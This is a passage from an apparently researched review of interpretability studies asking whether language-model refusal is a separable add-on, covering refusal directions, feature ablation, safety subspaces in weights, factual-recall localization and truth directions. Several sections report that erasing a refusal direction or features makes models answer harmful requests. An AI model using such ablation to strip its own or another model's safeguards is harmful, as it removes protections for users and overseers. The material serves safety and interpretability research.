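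Erasing directions revealed larger differences. Without the safety direction, the models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined 30 to 50 percent of the incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanizing requests. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds suppressed refusal broadly. Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into learned features. Many kinds of refusal shared a core of these features, while other features were specific to one kind or style.

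The cosines are weaker evidence of a shared core than they appear, because ten of the eleven directions start from the same set of harmless prompts. If the averages of three groups are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from one corner to the other two meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Two kinds of refusal with nothing in common could therefore produce that cosine. The case for a shared core depends on the shared features and the mixed direction.

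*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals to answer questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart, and the two kinds of request were also separable when the comparison left out harmless prompts. Disabling 250 of about 16,000 features, chosen for their link to harmful requests, reduced refusals of those requests from 100 to 55 percent and left refusals of questions about the model at 100 percent. Disabling 250 features linked to questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35 percent and left refusals of harmful requests at 95 percent. Most of the drop to 35 percent came from the model deflecting questions instead of formally refusing them.

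They also added the harmful-content direction while the model was declining questions about itself. The model still declined, but it used words such as "harmful" and "illegal" more often, at 10.37 per 100 tokens, up from 2.55. So part of the direction's effect is on phrasing. This fits the idea of a surface layer fairly well, although most comparisons used only 10 to 20 prompts.

### What produces the signal

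In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the network feeds into a refusal direction. They took the most effective direction at one layer in each of four models and traced it back through all the earlier attention and MLP layers and the initial conversion of tokens into vectors. They erased the direction from the output of only some of these parts, searching for a reduced set that would reproduce the full effect. The last column gives the rate of harmful answers when they erased the direction only from the parts outside that set.

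| Model | Parts in the set | Share of earlier parts | Share of full effect | Rate for the remaining parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 11 of 29 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

Siu and colleagues conclude that a model assembles refusal in a structured mechanism rather than encoding it diffusely. That seems right, but the sets of components they found sufficient for refusal include between a quarter and a half of everything upstream, which is a lot for an add-on. Smaller sets might also be sufficient. In Qwen and Mistral, components outside these sets retained a fair amount of control over refusal, a sign of redundancy. Attention layers supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, while the MLP contributions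 were more spread out and sometimes worked against refusal.

The same paper reports a second kind of sparsity, within the direction itself. Keeping only the largest 51 to 54 percent of its coordinates, which hold 95 percent of its squared length, preserved most of the effect. This is much less striking than the first kind, because a vector with entries drawn at random from a bell curve also has 95 percent of its squared length in its largest 55 percent or so. In the paper's tests, randomly rotated versions of the direction had almost no effect, but a rotated vector is a different direction and would probably not control refusal in any coordinates.

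The mechanism looks far smaller when researchers count connections. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) erased the refusal direction throughout Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and looked for connections between the model's parts that could restore the signal at layer 15. A connected set of 699 out of 260,956 connections (0.27 percent) restored 98.8 percent of it. In a related test, they disrupted the 3,000 highest-ranked connections, which sharply lowered the model's refusal score. Restoring only the activation along the refusal direction at layer 15 recovered 94 percent of the loss. They caution that their circuit restores a signal after one particular disruption and may not be the whole process by which the model forms that signal from a request.

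Other evidence, of varying strength, points to redundancy. A July 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct erased a separate refusal direction at each layer, and the result was the same when it spared layer 12, whose direction is the most effective. Its author infers that no single layer is necessary. However, the residual stream carries signals forward, so interventions at later layers would remove whatever layer 12 had written, even if that layer were the main source. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) has firmer evidence from weights. In all four models tested, two methods for selecting the top 1 percent of weights had only 3 to 6 percent of their combined selections in common, yet either selection was enough to install refusal. This is a stronger form of the instability that Li and colleagues found in safety regions.

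In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson traced the refusal signal to individual attention heads at the last token before the answer. The strongest head accounted for 11.7 percent of the measured effect, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 percent. MLP layers supplied 38 percent of what the network wrote at that position. So the signal comes from many components, even though the place where researchers intervene on it is narrow.

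The model's state at this token position also varies along relatively few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that 8 to 15 dimensions carry a substantial share of the variation there in each of the four models studied, compared with more than 33 at tokens within the text in the three models with reported figures. The model's decision about a moral question passes through the same few dimensions. A researcher who looks for any decision at this token will therefore tend to find a low-dimensional signal, so finding one for refusal is weaker evidence that refusal is an add-on.

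### Recognizing harm and refusing it

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguished a model's recognition of harm from its response to it by comparing hidden states at two tokens, the last token of the user's request and the last of the few fixed tokens that the chat template adds after it. The difference shows up when the model makes mistakes, either answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. When the model went on to answer a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the template it resembled those for harmless requests that the model answers. The first position mostly reflects what the request is, and the second what the model is about to do.

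Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so refusal alone cannot distinguish them. The researchers therefore devised a test in which seeing harm and refusing should produce opposite answers. After a request, such as one to make a cake, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. The normal answer for the cake is "No". A push toward refusal should also give "No", while a push toward seeing harm should give "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The study's conference slides report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2.

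Later work supports the separation more strongly than the causal test. *HARC* (2026) found that the relation between the two directions changes with depth and that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It found the same general structure in five model families. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the causal test with the appended question and got mixed results. The harmfulness direction reversed 33 percent of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23 percent at first, but none in a stricter version that compared it with random directions of equal strength.

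Refusal is more clearly concentrated than the recognition of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that refusal directions are similar across categories of risk, while harmfulness directions vary. Joad and colleagues similarly found that safety-related refusals grouped together and differed mainly from other kinds of refusal. But recognition is also somewhat concentrated, since a single direction could reverse a model's answer about whether a request was harmful. Knowing that a bomb is dangerous is hardly an add-on, so recognizing harm is another integrated ability that researchers can control through a single direction.

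A model's internal signal of harm can also outlast its refusals. The signal survived when researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, so a model that no longer refuses can still represent a request as harmful.

The link between refusal and a model's wider moral understanding may matter more to whether refusal is a value than the size of either. A refusal that draws on that understanding is a better candidate for a value than one triggered by a few signs of danger. Reblitz-Richardson tested this link by patching, using 42 pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral verdicts. After identifying a set of directions that carry moral content in OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request to its partner within only the top *k* of those directions. The measure is the share of the full patch's effect that this restricted patch reproduces.

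| Number of moral directions (*k*) | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Moral judgment kept using more of the content as *k* grew, while refusal leveled off at about a quarter, roughly what a single harm direction achieves. So OLMo-3 seems to refuse based on a narrow cue, although it has a much richer representation available. Reblitz-Richardson did not compute a confidence interval for the gap at each *k*, and the interval for a related overall difference includes zero, so the result needs testing on a larger sample.

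In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions at a matching depth reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, so its refusals appear to draw on moral content about as broadly as its judgments do. This is also the model whose moral judgments got worse when its refusal direction was removed. Together, these findings are the best evidence so far that refusal can be partly integrated. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to draw a conclusion.

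GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before answering, and that reasoning affects whether it refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson began the model's reasoning with an analysis that treated a harmless request as suspicious, the model refused in all seven cases. Whether refusal is an add-on may therefore vary between model families.

### The search for a safety subspace

The evidence so far has mostly concerned activations, but Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied how training changes the weights. Several proposed defenses assume that safety training moves the weights along separate directions. If so, a developer could fine-tune a model for a new task and filter out any part of the change that threatens safety. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

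They first subtracted the weights of the base model from those of the finished assistant:

Δ_safety = W_assistant − W_base

For each weight matrix, they ranked the directions of this change by size and took the top *k* as the candidate "safety subspace". Turning a base model into an assistant involves much more than safety, so they repeated the analysis with base models they had trained only on safe responses.

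They then trained the assistants further, either on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful examples. Each run produced its own change in the weights, Δ_task. Writing *P* for the operation that keeps only the part of a change inside the candidate subspace, they built test models with the weights

W_test = W_assistant + P Δ_task

If the subspace were specific to safety, a larger share of the weight changes from harmful training than from mathematics training should lie inside it. Keeping only the changes inside the subspace should then preserve the harmful behavior but lose most of the improvement in mathematics. The researchers compared this subspace with random subspaces of the same size.

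Neither prediction held. The share of a change that fell inside the subspace grew in proportion to the subspace's size. It was the same whether the training was harmful or useful, and whether the subspace was the candidate or a random one. Changes inside the candidate subspace did affect behavior more than equally large changes elsewhere, but this was true of mathematics scores as well as harmfulness.

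Some models were trained on a mixture of one harmful example for every four mathematics problems. One of them, Qwen-2.5 1.5B, started with a mathematics accuracy of 0.47 and a harmfulness score of 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping the part of the change within the top half of the directions raised these to 0.55 and 1.80, while a random subspace of the same size raised them only to 0.52 and 1.68. The gaps show that both kinds of learning benefit, but they are small and vary with *k*, so they don't show that both benefit equally.

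The reverse experiment matters more for defenses. The researchers removed the part of the mixed-training update that lay inside the candidate subspace and kept the rest. Harmfulness fell, but so did performance in mathematics. Removing the top directions hurt mathematics more than removing random directions did, and it did not reduce harmfulness any more.

Ponkshe and colleagues also checked whether the safety subspace was somewhere else by comparing the main directions of the different weight changes, using a score from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 1 for identical ones. In the standard assistants, the largest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics training. In the models trained only on safe responses, it was between mathematics training and safety training. Safety training and harmful training overlapped less, although one would expect them to share directions because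 they push the same behavior in opposite ways. The results were similar when the researchers used direct preference optimization for the safety training.

In their last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations on 5,000 prompts from each of several collections. The activations for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for harmless mathematics questions. They conclude that safety is "highly entangled with the general learning components of the model".

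### How both results can be true

This last experiment need not contradict the finding by Arditi and colleagues that one direction separates harmful from harmless requests well enough to control refusal. Two groups of activations can use nearly all the same directions and still differ reliably along one of them, because the overlap score compares which directions the groups use and can miss where they lie along them. Suppose that on one axis harmless requests have values around 1 and harmful requests values around 4. The axis counts toward the overlap because both groups use it, but their averages differ by about 3, and subtracting them recovers the axis exactly. The measurements also differ in position, since Ponkshe and colleagues recorded activations at the last token the model generated, while the refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt.

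The result about weights is compatible with a removable direction for another reason. The strength of the refusal signal is a sum of many contributions:

strength = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n

If 1,000 sources each contribute 0.01 along the refusal direction, the total is 10. Removing one source lowers the total by 0.1 percent, but erasing the direction sets it to zero. The sources may also contribute to grammar, topic and tone, so changing their weights would disturb all of those, while erasing the direction would not. Erasing a direction throughout a network is equivalent to a very low-rank change in the weights that alters nearly every entry of the matrices involved.

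Wei and colleagues' 3 percent figure is also consistent with this account. They searched for weights whose removal hurts refusal but spares ordinary tasks, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether learning to be safe, learning to be harmful and learning mathematics change a model along different directions. A network can have weights needed only for refusal and still change along the same directions whatever it learns afterward.

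A behavior built from shared parts can therefore be as easy to erase as one that training added separately. A better guide to integration is what else a model loses when its refusals are erased, and Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3 differ in this respect.

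## Factual recall and what post-training leaves in place

Factual recall is evidence against treating concentration as a sign of an add-on. Models acquire this ability in pretraining and use it all the time, and nobody would call a model's knowledge of geography an add-on. Yet researchers reported small, identifiable sites for individual facts well before anyone found a refusal direction.

### Tracing a single fact

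In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for single neurons that express a fact in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. For a query such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised each MLP neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value and added up how strongly the probability of "Dublin" responded. They kept only the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact out of roughly 37,000. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent.

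The figure of four neurons partly reflects the cutoff, which Dai and colleagues adjusted until the average fell between two and five. A 29 percent drop leaves most of the probability in place, so other components must be able to supply much of the answer. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capital cities, shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, which suggests that some respond to the relation rather than the particular fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) calls it ambitious to claim that such neurons store knowledge, and recounts earlier findings that MLP neurons responded to shallow patterns, such as periods of time ending in the letter "a".

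Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, moved from neurons to layers and introduced causal tracing, a form of patching. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model should complete with "Seattle". The procedure runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves the activations at every layer and token.
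2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model no longer has a clear subject, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back one saved activation, at one layer and one token, and lets the rest of the computation continue.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation carried information that the answer needs. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express the effect as a share of what the noise took away:

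tracing effect = [P(restored) − P(corrupted)] / [P(clean) − P(corrupted)]

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring an activation in the corrupted run raised the probability to 0.5 (an invented figure), the tracing effect would be 0.499 / 0.922, or about 0.54. A single MLP layer usually contributes too little to measure, so researchers tend to restore several neighboring layers together.

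Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the model's state at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs recovered 1.6. They therefore proposed that middle MLP layers look up facts about a subject and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

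They tested this by editing the model with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a lookup table. Given a vector k that represents a subject, W returns a vector v containing facts about it. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME first finds a vector v* that would produce the answer "Paris". It then makes a rank-1 change to W so that W k = v*, with as little effect as possible on other entries. In a standard test, edited models gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. Tracing had pointed to the middle layers, and editing a middle layer worked, so the two results seemed to confirm each other.

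### Why location does not predict editing

Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing and editing results agree for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, measured each fact's tracing effect layer by layer, and used ROME to replace the fact with a false one at each of nine layers. They measured success by how far the edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If edits worked best where the model stores a fact, a strong tracing effect at a layer should have predicted a successful edit there.

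Edits did not succeed more often where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

One reason for the weak correlation is that ROME worked nearly everywhere. Its average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little where success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried five editing tasks with four methods, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. That maximum came from an artificial task they had designed to resemble tracing. Tracing was no more useful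 for the 74 facts whose effects were confined to a few layers, where a definite location is most plausible.

Two of their results bear directly on the add-on debate. The first is about erasing facts, the closest of the five tasks to erasing refusal. When the researchers erased facts by fine-tuning a single layer, the choice of layer explained 64.3 percent of the variation, and tracing added only 0.3 points to that figure. The second is about side effects, such as whether an edit to a fact about Paris also changed the model's answer about Marseille. Tracing added at most 2 points to the variation explained in that measure. Knowing that a fact passes through a layer therefore barely helped predict whether an edit there would work or whether it would spare similar facts. Even for knowledge that seems to come in separate items, locating it in a layer does not imply that it can be separated there.

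Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so a strong enough edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. On this view, the places where tracing finds information flowing in the unedited model may differ from the places where an edit can interfere with that flow.

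Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a sharper version of the problem in truthfulness, a behavior closer to a value. An earlier method had identified 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, as carrying truthfulness. Steering those heads made answers on TruthfulQA more truthful, while steering 16 random heads had much less effect. Wang and Veitch then used preference training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and the effect came close to that of fine-tuning the whole model. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five were each sufficient.

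So even when changing one small part of a model is enough to produce a behavior, the behavior need not be located there. This is a serious problem for experiments that induce a behavior with a trained edit, but less of one for the refusal direction, because erasing that direction removes a signal the model computes on its own.

### What later work adds

Newer studies also find that where a fact is located does not always predict where editing works best, though location is still informative. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. In two such models, LLaDA and Dream, three methods of locating facts gave closely matching results, identifying the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Tracing identified the same site in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. In LLaDA, the layers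 with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit (a rank correlation of 0.98). In Dream, edits worked across a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was 0.33. The 0.98 correlation does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because Park and Jo compared layer averages, not individual facts.

Their results also show that the concentration of a fact can change while the knowledge remains. Dream started from the weights of Qwen 2.5 and was then trained to fill in masked tokens. For facts to which the two models gave similar probabilities, the peak tracing effect in Dream was 41 to 72 percent of the peak in Qwen. Park and Jo conclude that recall in the diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions. Knowledge of geography was not an add-on before or after this training, so the change in concentration reflects how the model learned to predict text.

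The location of a single fact can depend on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20 of GPT-2 XL, depending on which of three wordings they used. They also edited Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. "South" became the leading candidate for the next word only at layer 42 in the original model, while "Germany" already led at layer 24 in the edited one. These are single examples, but they fit the idea that an edit overrides a fact instead of rewriting it where it was stored.

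Knowing where a fact is stored might be more useful if methods for finding it were better. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained personal details of invented people into models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into groups and let training on each group change only a random 5 percent of the weights in most layers, so they knew in advance where the details were stored. Existing methods for making a model forget such details suppressed them in the output but largely missed the right weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers gave a simple method the right weights, the erasure was strong and much harder to reverse.

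Flaws in tracing may therefore partly explain why it fails to predict where editing works. But Boglioni and colleagues forced their facts into separate weights, which ordinary pretraining does not do. They also cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues that agrees with Hase and colleagues about common localization methods. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests that the stage of recall matters too. It proposes editing the layers that look up a fact rather than the later ones that extract the answer, because an attacker might find another way to extract any knowledge left in the residual stream.

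How much a piece of knowledge overlaps with other knowledge may matter more than where it is stored, and counting components does not measure this overlap. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the three forgetting algorithms the same and varied only the model. With every algorithm, models with more disentangled representations could forget the target while losing less of everything else.

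### Base models and their assistants

Step 2 of the inference also depends on what post-training changes. In the most direct comparison, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence in base models and in assistants made from them. For their main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they compared the base model with the developer's finished assistant (Instruct) and with a version that other researchers had made from the same base by supervised fine-tuning alone. The comparison covers only two or three model families for each function, no model above 9 billion parameters, and mostly short statements that are plainly true or false.

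Du and colleagues studied knowledge using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model saw four solved examples and then had to label a statement TRUE or FALSE. They ran the model on the false statement, replaced the activation at one layer and token with the one from the true statement, and recorded log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]. They repeated this for every layer and token to map where knowledge affects the answer.

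For Llama, the base model's maps had correlations of 0.980 to 0.998 with Instruct's on seven datasets, including one of facts taken from the fine-tuning data, and matched the fine-tuned version's about as well. Mistral gave similar results, except for a correlation of −0.08 between the base model and the fine-tuned version on negated statements about Spanish words. The fine-tuned version gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78 percent on false statements, so there was little for patching to detect.

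These correlations probably make the maps look a little more alike than they are. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of the range to zero, so two maps automatically agree wherever neither shows a strong effect. Individual points on the Llama maps still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps also show where information passes through, and Hase and colleagues found that this is a poor guide to where someone could remove it. But the main sites clearly stay in the same place.

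The representations at those sites change more than the locations do. Du and colleagues also patched activations from each model into the other. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training evidently keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones, so it changes even factual recall to some extent.

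Other evidence also indicates that post-training barely changes the components used for factual recall. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the late attention heads that retrieve answers in Llama-3.1-8B. The ten strongest had an average effect of 0.118 in the base model and 0.117 in the post-trained model. Post-training did, however, strengthen the components that carry an opinion stated in the prompt.

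*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B step by step during supervised fine-tuning. The MLP parts, which earlier work associates with factual knowledge, stayed largely in place, but the attention parts moved a lot. This happened even on a task the model already performed with over 85 percent accuracy. So the movement of a mechanism during post-training does not show that post-training created the ability.

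For truthfulness, Du and colleagues took the difference between each model's mean activations on true and false statements. The resulting directions were very similar in all three versions of Llama. They then used each direction as a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They computed it from five datasets and tested it on a sixth. On Instruct's activations, the base model's probe scored between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than Instruct's own. In Mistral, the range was from 0.2 points lower to 4.7 points higher.

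Adding or subtracting the base model's direction in Instruct also switched its answers between TRUE and FALSE about as effectively as Instruct's own direction did. On a scale where 1 means a complete switch, the two never differed by more than 0.04. The ability to label a supplied statement as true or false evidently comes from pretraining and survives post-training almost unchanged, though it is much narrower than being truthful in conversation.

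Assistants tend to be more confident than base models, and Du and colleagues looked for the cause in entropy neurons, which are neurons in the last MLP layer that sharpen or flatten the next-token distribution while hardly affecting which token ranks first. They identified ten in each model, and 8 to 10 of these were the same in the base and post-trained versions, with nearly identical weight statistics. They conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. However, they compared the neurons' weights but not their activations, so earlier layers might still drive the same neurons differently after post-training.

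### The refusal direction before and after post-training

Refusal changed most. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each model using Arditi and colleagues' method, then tested whether the base model's direction worked in the assistant. The table shows the percentage of requests each assistant refused.

| Assistant | Harmful requests: intact | Own direction erased | Base direction erased | Harmless requests: intact | Own direction added | Base direction added |
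|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |

In Llama and Gemma, the base model's direction had little effect on the assistant. Du and colleagues draw the same conclusion for Qwen, but their results do not really support it. Erasing the base direction in Qwen lowered refusals from 85 to 13 percent, which is most of the drop produced by erasing the assistant's own direction. The base direction was much less effective at inducing refusals.

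The researchers chose the most effective layer and token for each model separately. In Llama, the base model's direction came from the fourth-to-last token of the prompt and Instruct's from the last. The previous section described evidence that recognition of harm and the decision to refuse appear at different tokens, so some of the difference between the directions may come from where the researchers measured them. That cannot be the whole explanation, because both of Gemma's directions came from the same layer and the last token, and they still transferred poorly.

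In the supervised version of Llama, erasing the model's own refusal direction lowered its refusals of harmful requests only from 99 to 79 percent, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85 percent of harmless ones. Du and colleagues suggest that this version is more inclined to refuse in general, and that preference optimization reduced this tendency in Instruct. But two teams trained these versions separately from the same base model, using different data, so the difference could come from the data as easily as from the method.

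Despite these problems, comparing truthfulness and refusal is useful. In the same assistant, subtracting averages gives a direction that controls each behavior. The truthfulness direction was already present in the base model, while the base model's refusal direction was mostly different from the assistant's. Finding a single direction that controls a behavior therefore cannot show which stage of training produced it. Truthfulness also adds a case to the denominator of the likelihood ratio with the same extreme form of concentration as refusal, which ordinary circuits of a few hundred neurons did not provide.

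### Base models that already refuse

*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) concludes that in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training strengthens a refusal mechanism that pretraining has already built. The footnote in the 2024 post had assumed that post-training created refusal from nothing, as a new direction might suggest. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of these two models and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48 percent on average, compared with 90 percent for their chat versions. In Qwen and Gemma, erasing the refusal direction almost eliminated the base models' refusals, and adding it produced more of them.

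Kissane and colleagues showed that a direction from the chat model works in the base model, while Du and colleagues found that, for Gemma, a direction from the base model mostly fails in the chat model. Both can be true if the base model's direction contains a small refusal signal mixed with much else. In an invented example, the second entry of *h* carries refusal, and the chat model's direction is (0, 10). The base model refuses less, so its direction mostly reflects other differences between harmful and harmless requests and is (3, 1). Erasing the chat direction sets the second entry to zero in either model. Erasing the base direction from a chat model's state of (0, 10) leaves (−3, 9), so nine tenths of the refusal signal remains.

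LLaMA 1 fits the idea of strengthening less well. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but often bluntly or by claiming not to understand, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction made the base model refuse more, but erasing one did not stop its refusals. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding that model's own refusal direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 59 percent, while erasing it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21 to 17 percent. Refusal looks less concentrated in these two base models than in the finished assistants, which suggests that post-training may have turned a loose tendency into a single strong signal.

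The figure of 48 percent probably overstates how much the base models object to harm. Both teams counted any response that began with a phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal, even if it only claimed not to know how. One commenter on the post by Kissane and colleagues suggests that such sentences are common on the internet. Another points out that a base model predicts what a character would say, and would probably predict fewer moral objections from a henchman than from an assistant. Pythia 12B, an older base model with publicly known training data, refused 13 percent of harmful requests after a prompt with only "User" and "Assistant" labels. It refused all of them after a prompt that described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals were claims of inability.

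Pretraining data may also contain the results of earlier safety training. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were released after ChatGPT, so their training text could include its refusals. Developers also shape pretraining data on purpose. Commenters on the post quote the Qwen 2 technical report, which describes adding instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and the Gemma 2 report, which describes filtering out unsafe text. LLaMA 1 is the better test because its training data predates ChatGPT, and it refused too. Some ability to refuse can therefore develop without copying ChatGPT, but the base versions of newer models no longer reliably show what a network is like before safety training.

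## Truthfulness and lying

"Honesty" in a language model can mean at least three things: the model represents internally whether a statement is true, its statements match what it represents as true, or it has a general disposition not to deceive. Only the third would count as a value. The first two can be present without the third, in people as well as in models. For example, a car dealer who knows about a cracked engine block can make only true statements and still deceive the buyer by steering the conversation away from it.

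Du and colleagues found that post-training left the truth direction almost unchanged, but that direction concerns only the model's internal representation. Many tests of honesty instead measure whether answers are correct. A model that gives a false answer on TruthfulQA may be misinformed, or it may represent the right answer and not give it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated these cases by first eliciting what a model believes and then pressing it to say something else. It found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

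### Finding a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a truth direction in three Llama 2 models, using short statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Patching showed that information about a whole statement gathers at its end, often at the period. They computed the difference between the mean activations at that point for true and false statements.

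Such a direction might reflect something about cities or how probable a sentence is, so Marks and Tegmark tested it on new topics. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95 percent accuracy. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some sets, including ones where true sentences tend to be improbable. For example, France is the country to which the 70-billion-parameter model assigns the highest probability after "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the sentence false.

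They also added or subtracted the direction while the model labeled statements TRUE or FALSE. On a scale where 1 means a complete switch, a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making the 13-billion-parameter model treat false statements as true, and 0.97 for the reverse. The direction for probable text scored 0.70 and 0.54 for the same two changes. In the Spanish statements used for this test, truth and probability are closely correlated, so probability may account for a good part of the effect.

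Negation was the biggest problem for early truth probes. One can score a probe by how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means it always ranks the false statement higher. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements scored almost 1 on such statements from layer 4 onward, but close to 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

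Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained such failures in 2024 by proposing that truth occupies two dimensions. As *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) sets out the calculation, one computes a separate direction for affirmative and for negated statements:

t_A = mean(h | affirmative, true) − mean(h | affirmative, false)

t_N = mean(h | negated, true) − mean(h | negated, false)

The sum t_A + t_N gives a general truth direction, and the difference t_A − t_N gives a direction along which true statements score higher than false ones when affirmative but lower when negated. Suppose t_A = (1, 2) and t_N = (1, −2). A probe along t_A ranks negated statements backward, because true ones score 3 lower than false ones (1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3). The sum is (2, 0), and a probe along it ranks both affirmative and negated statements correctly.

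This kind of general direction can survive a lot of further training. *Social Priors* (2026) computed one in Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 adapted versions of the model, where it scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on new statements.

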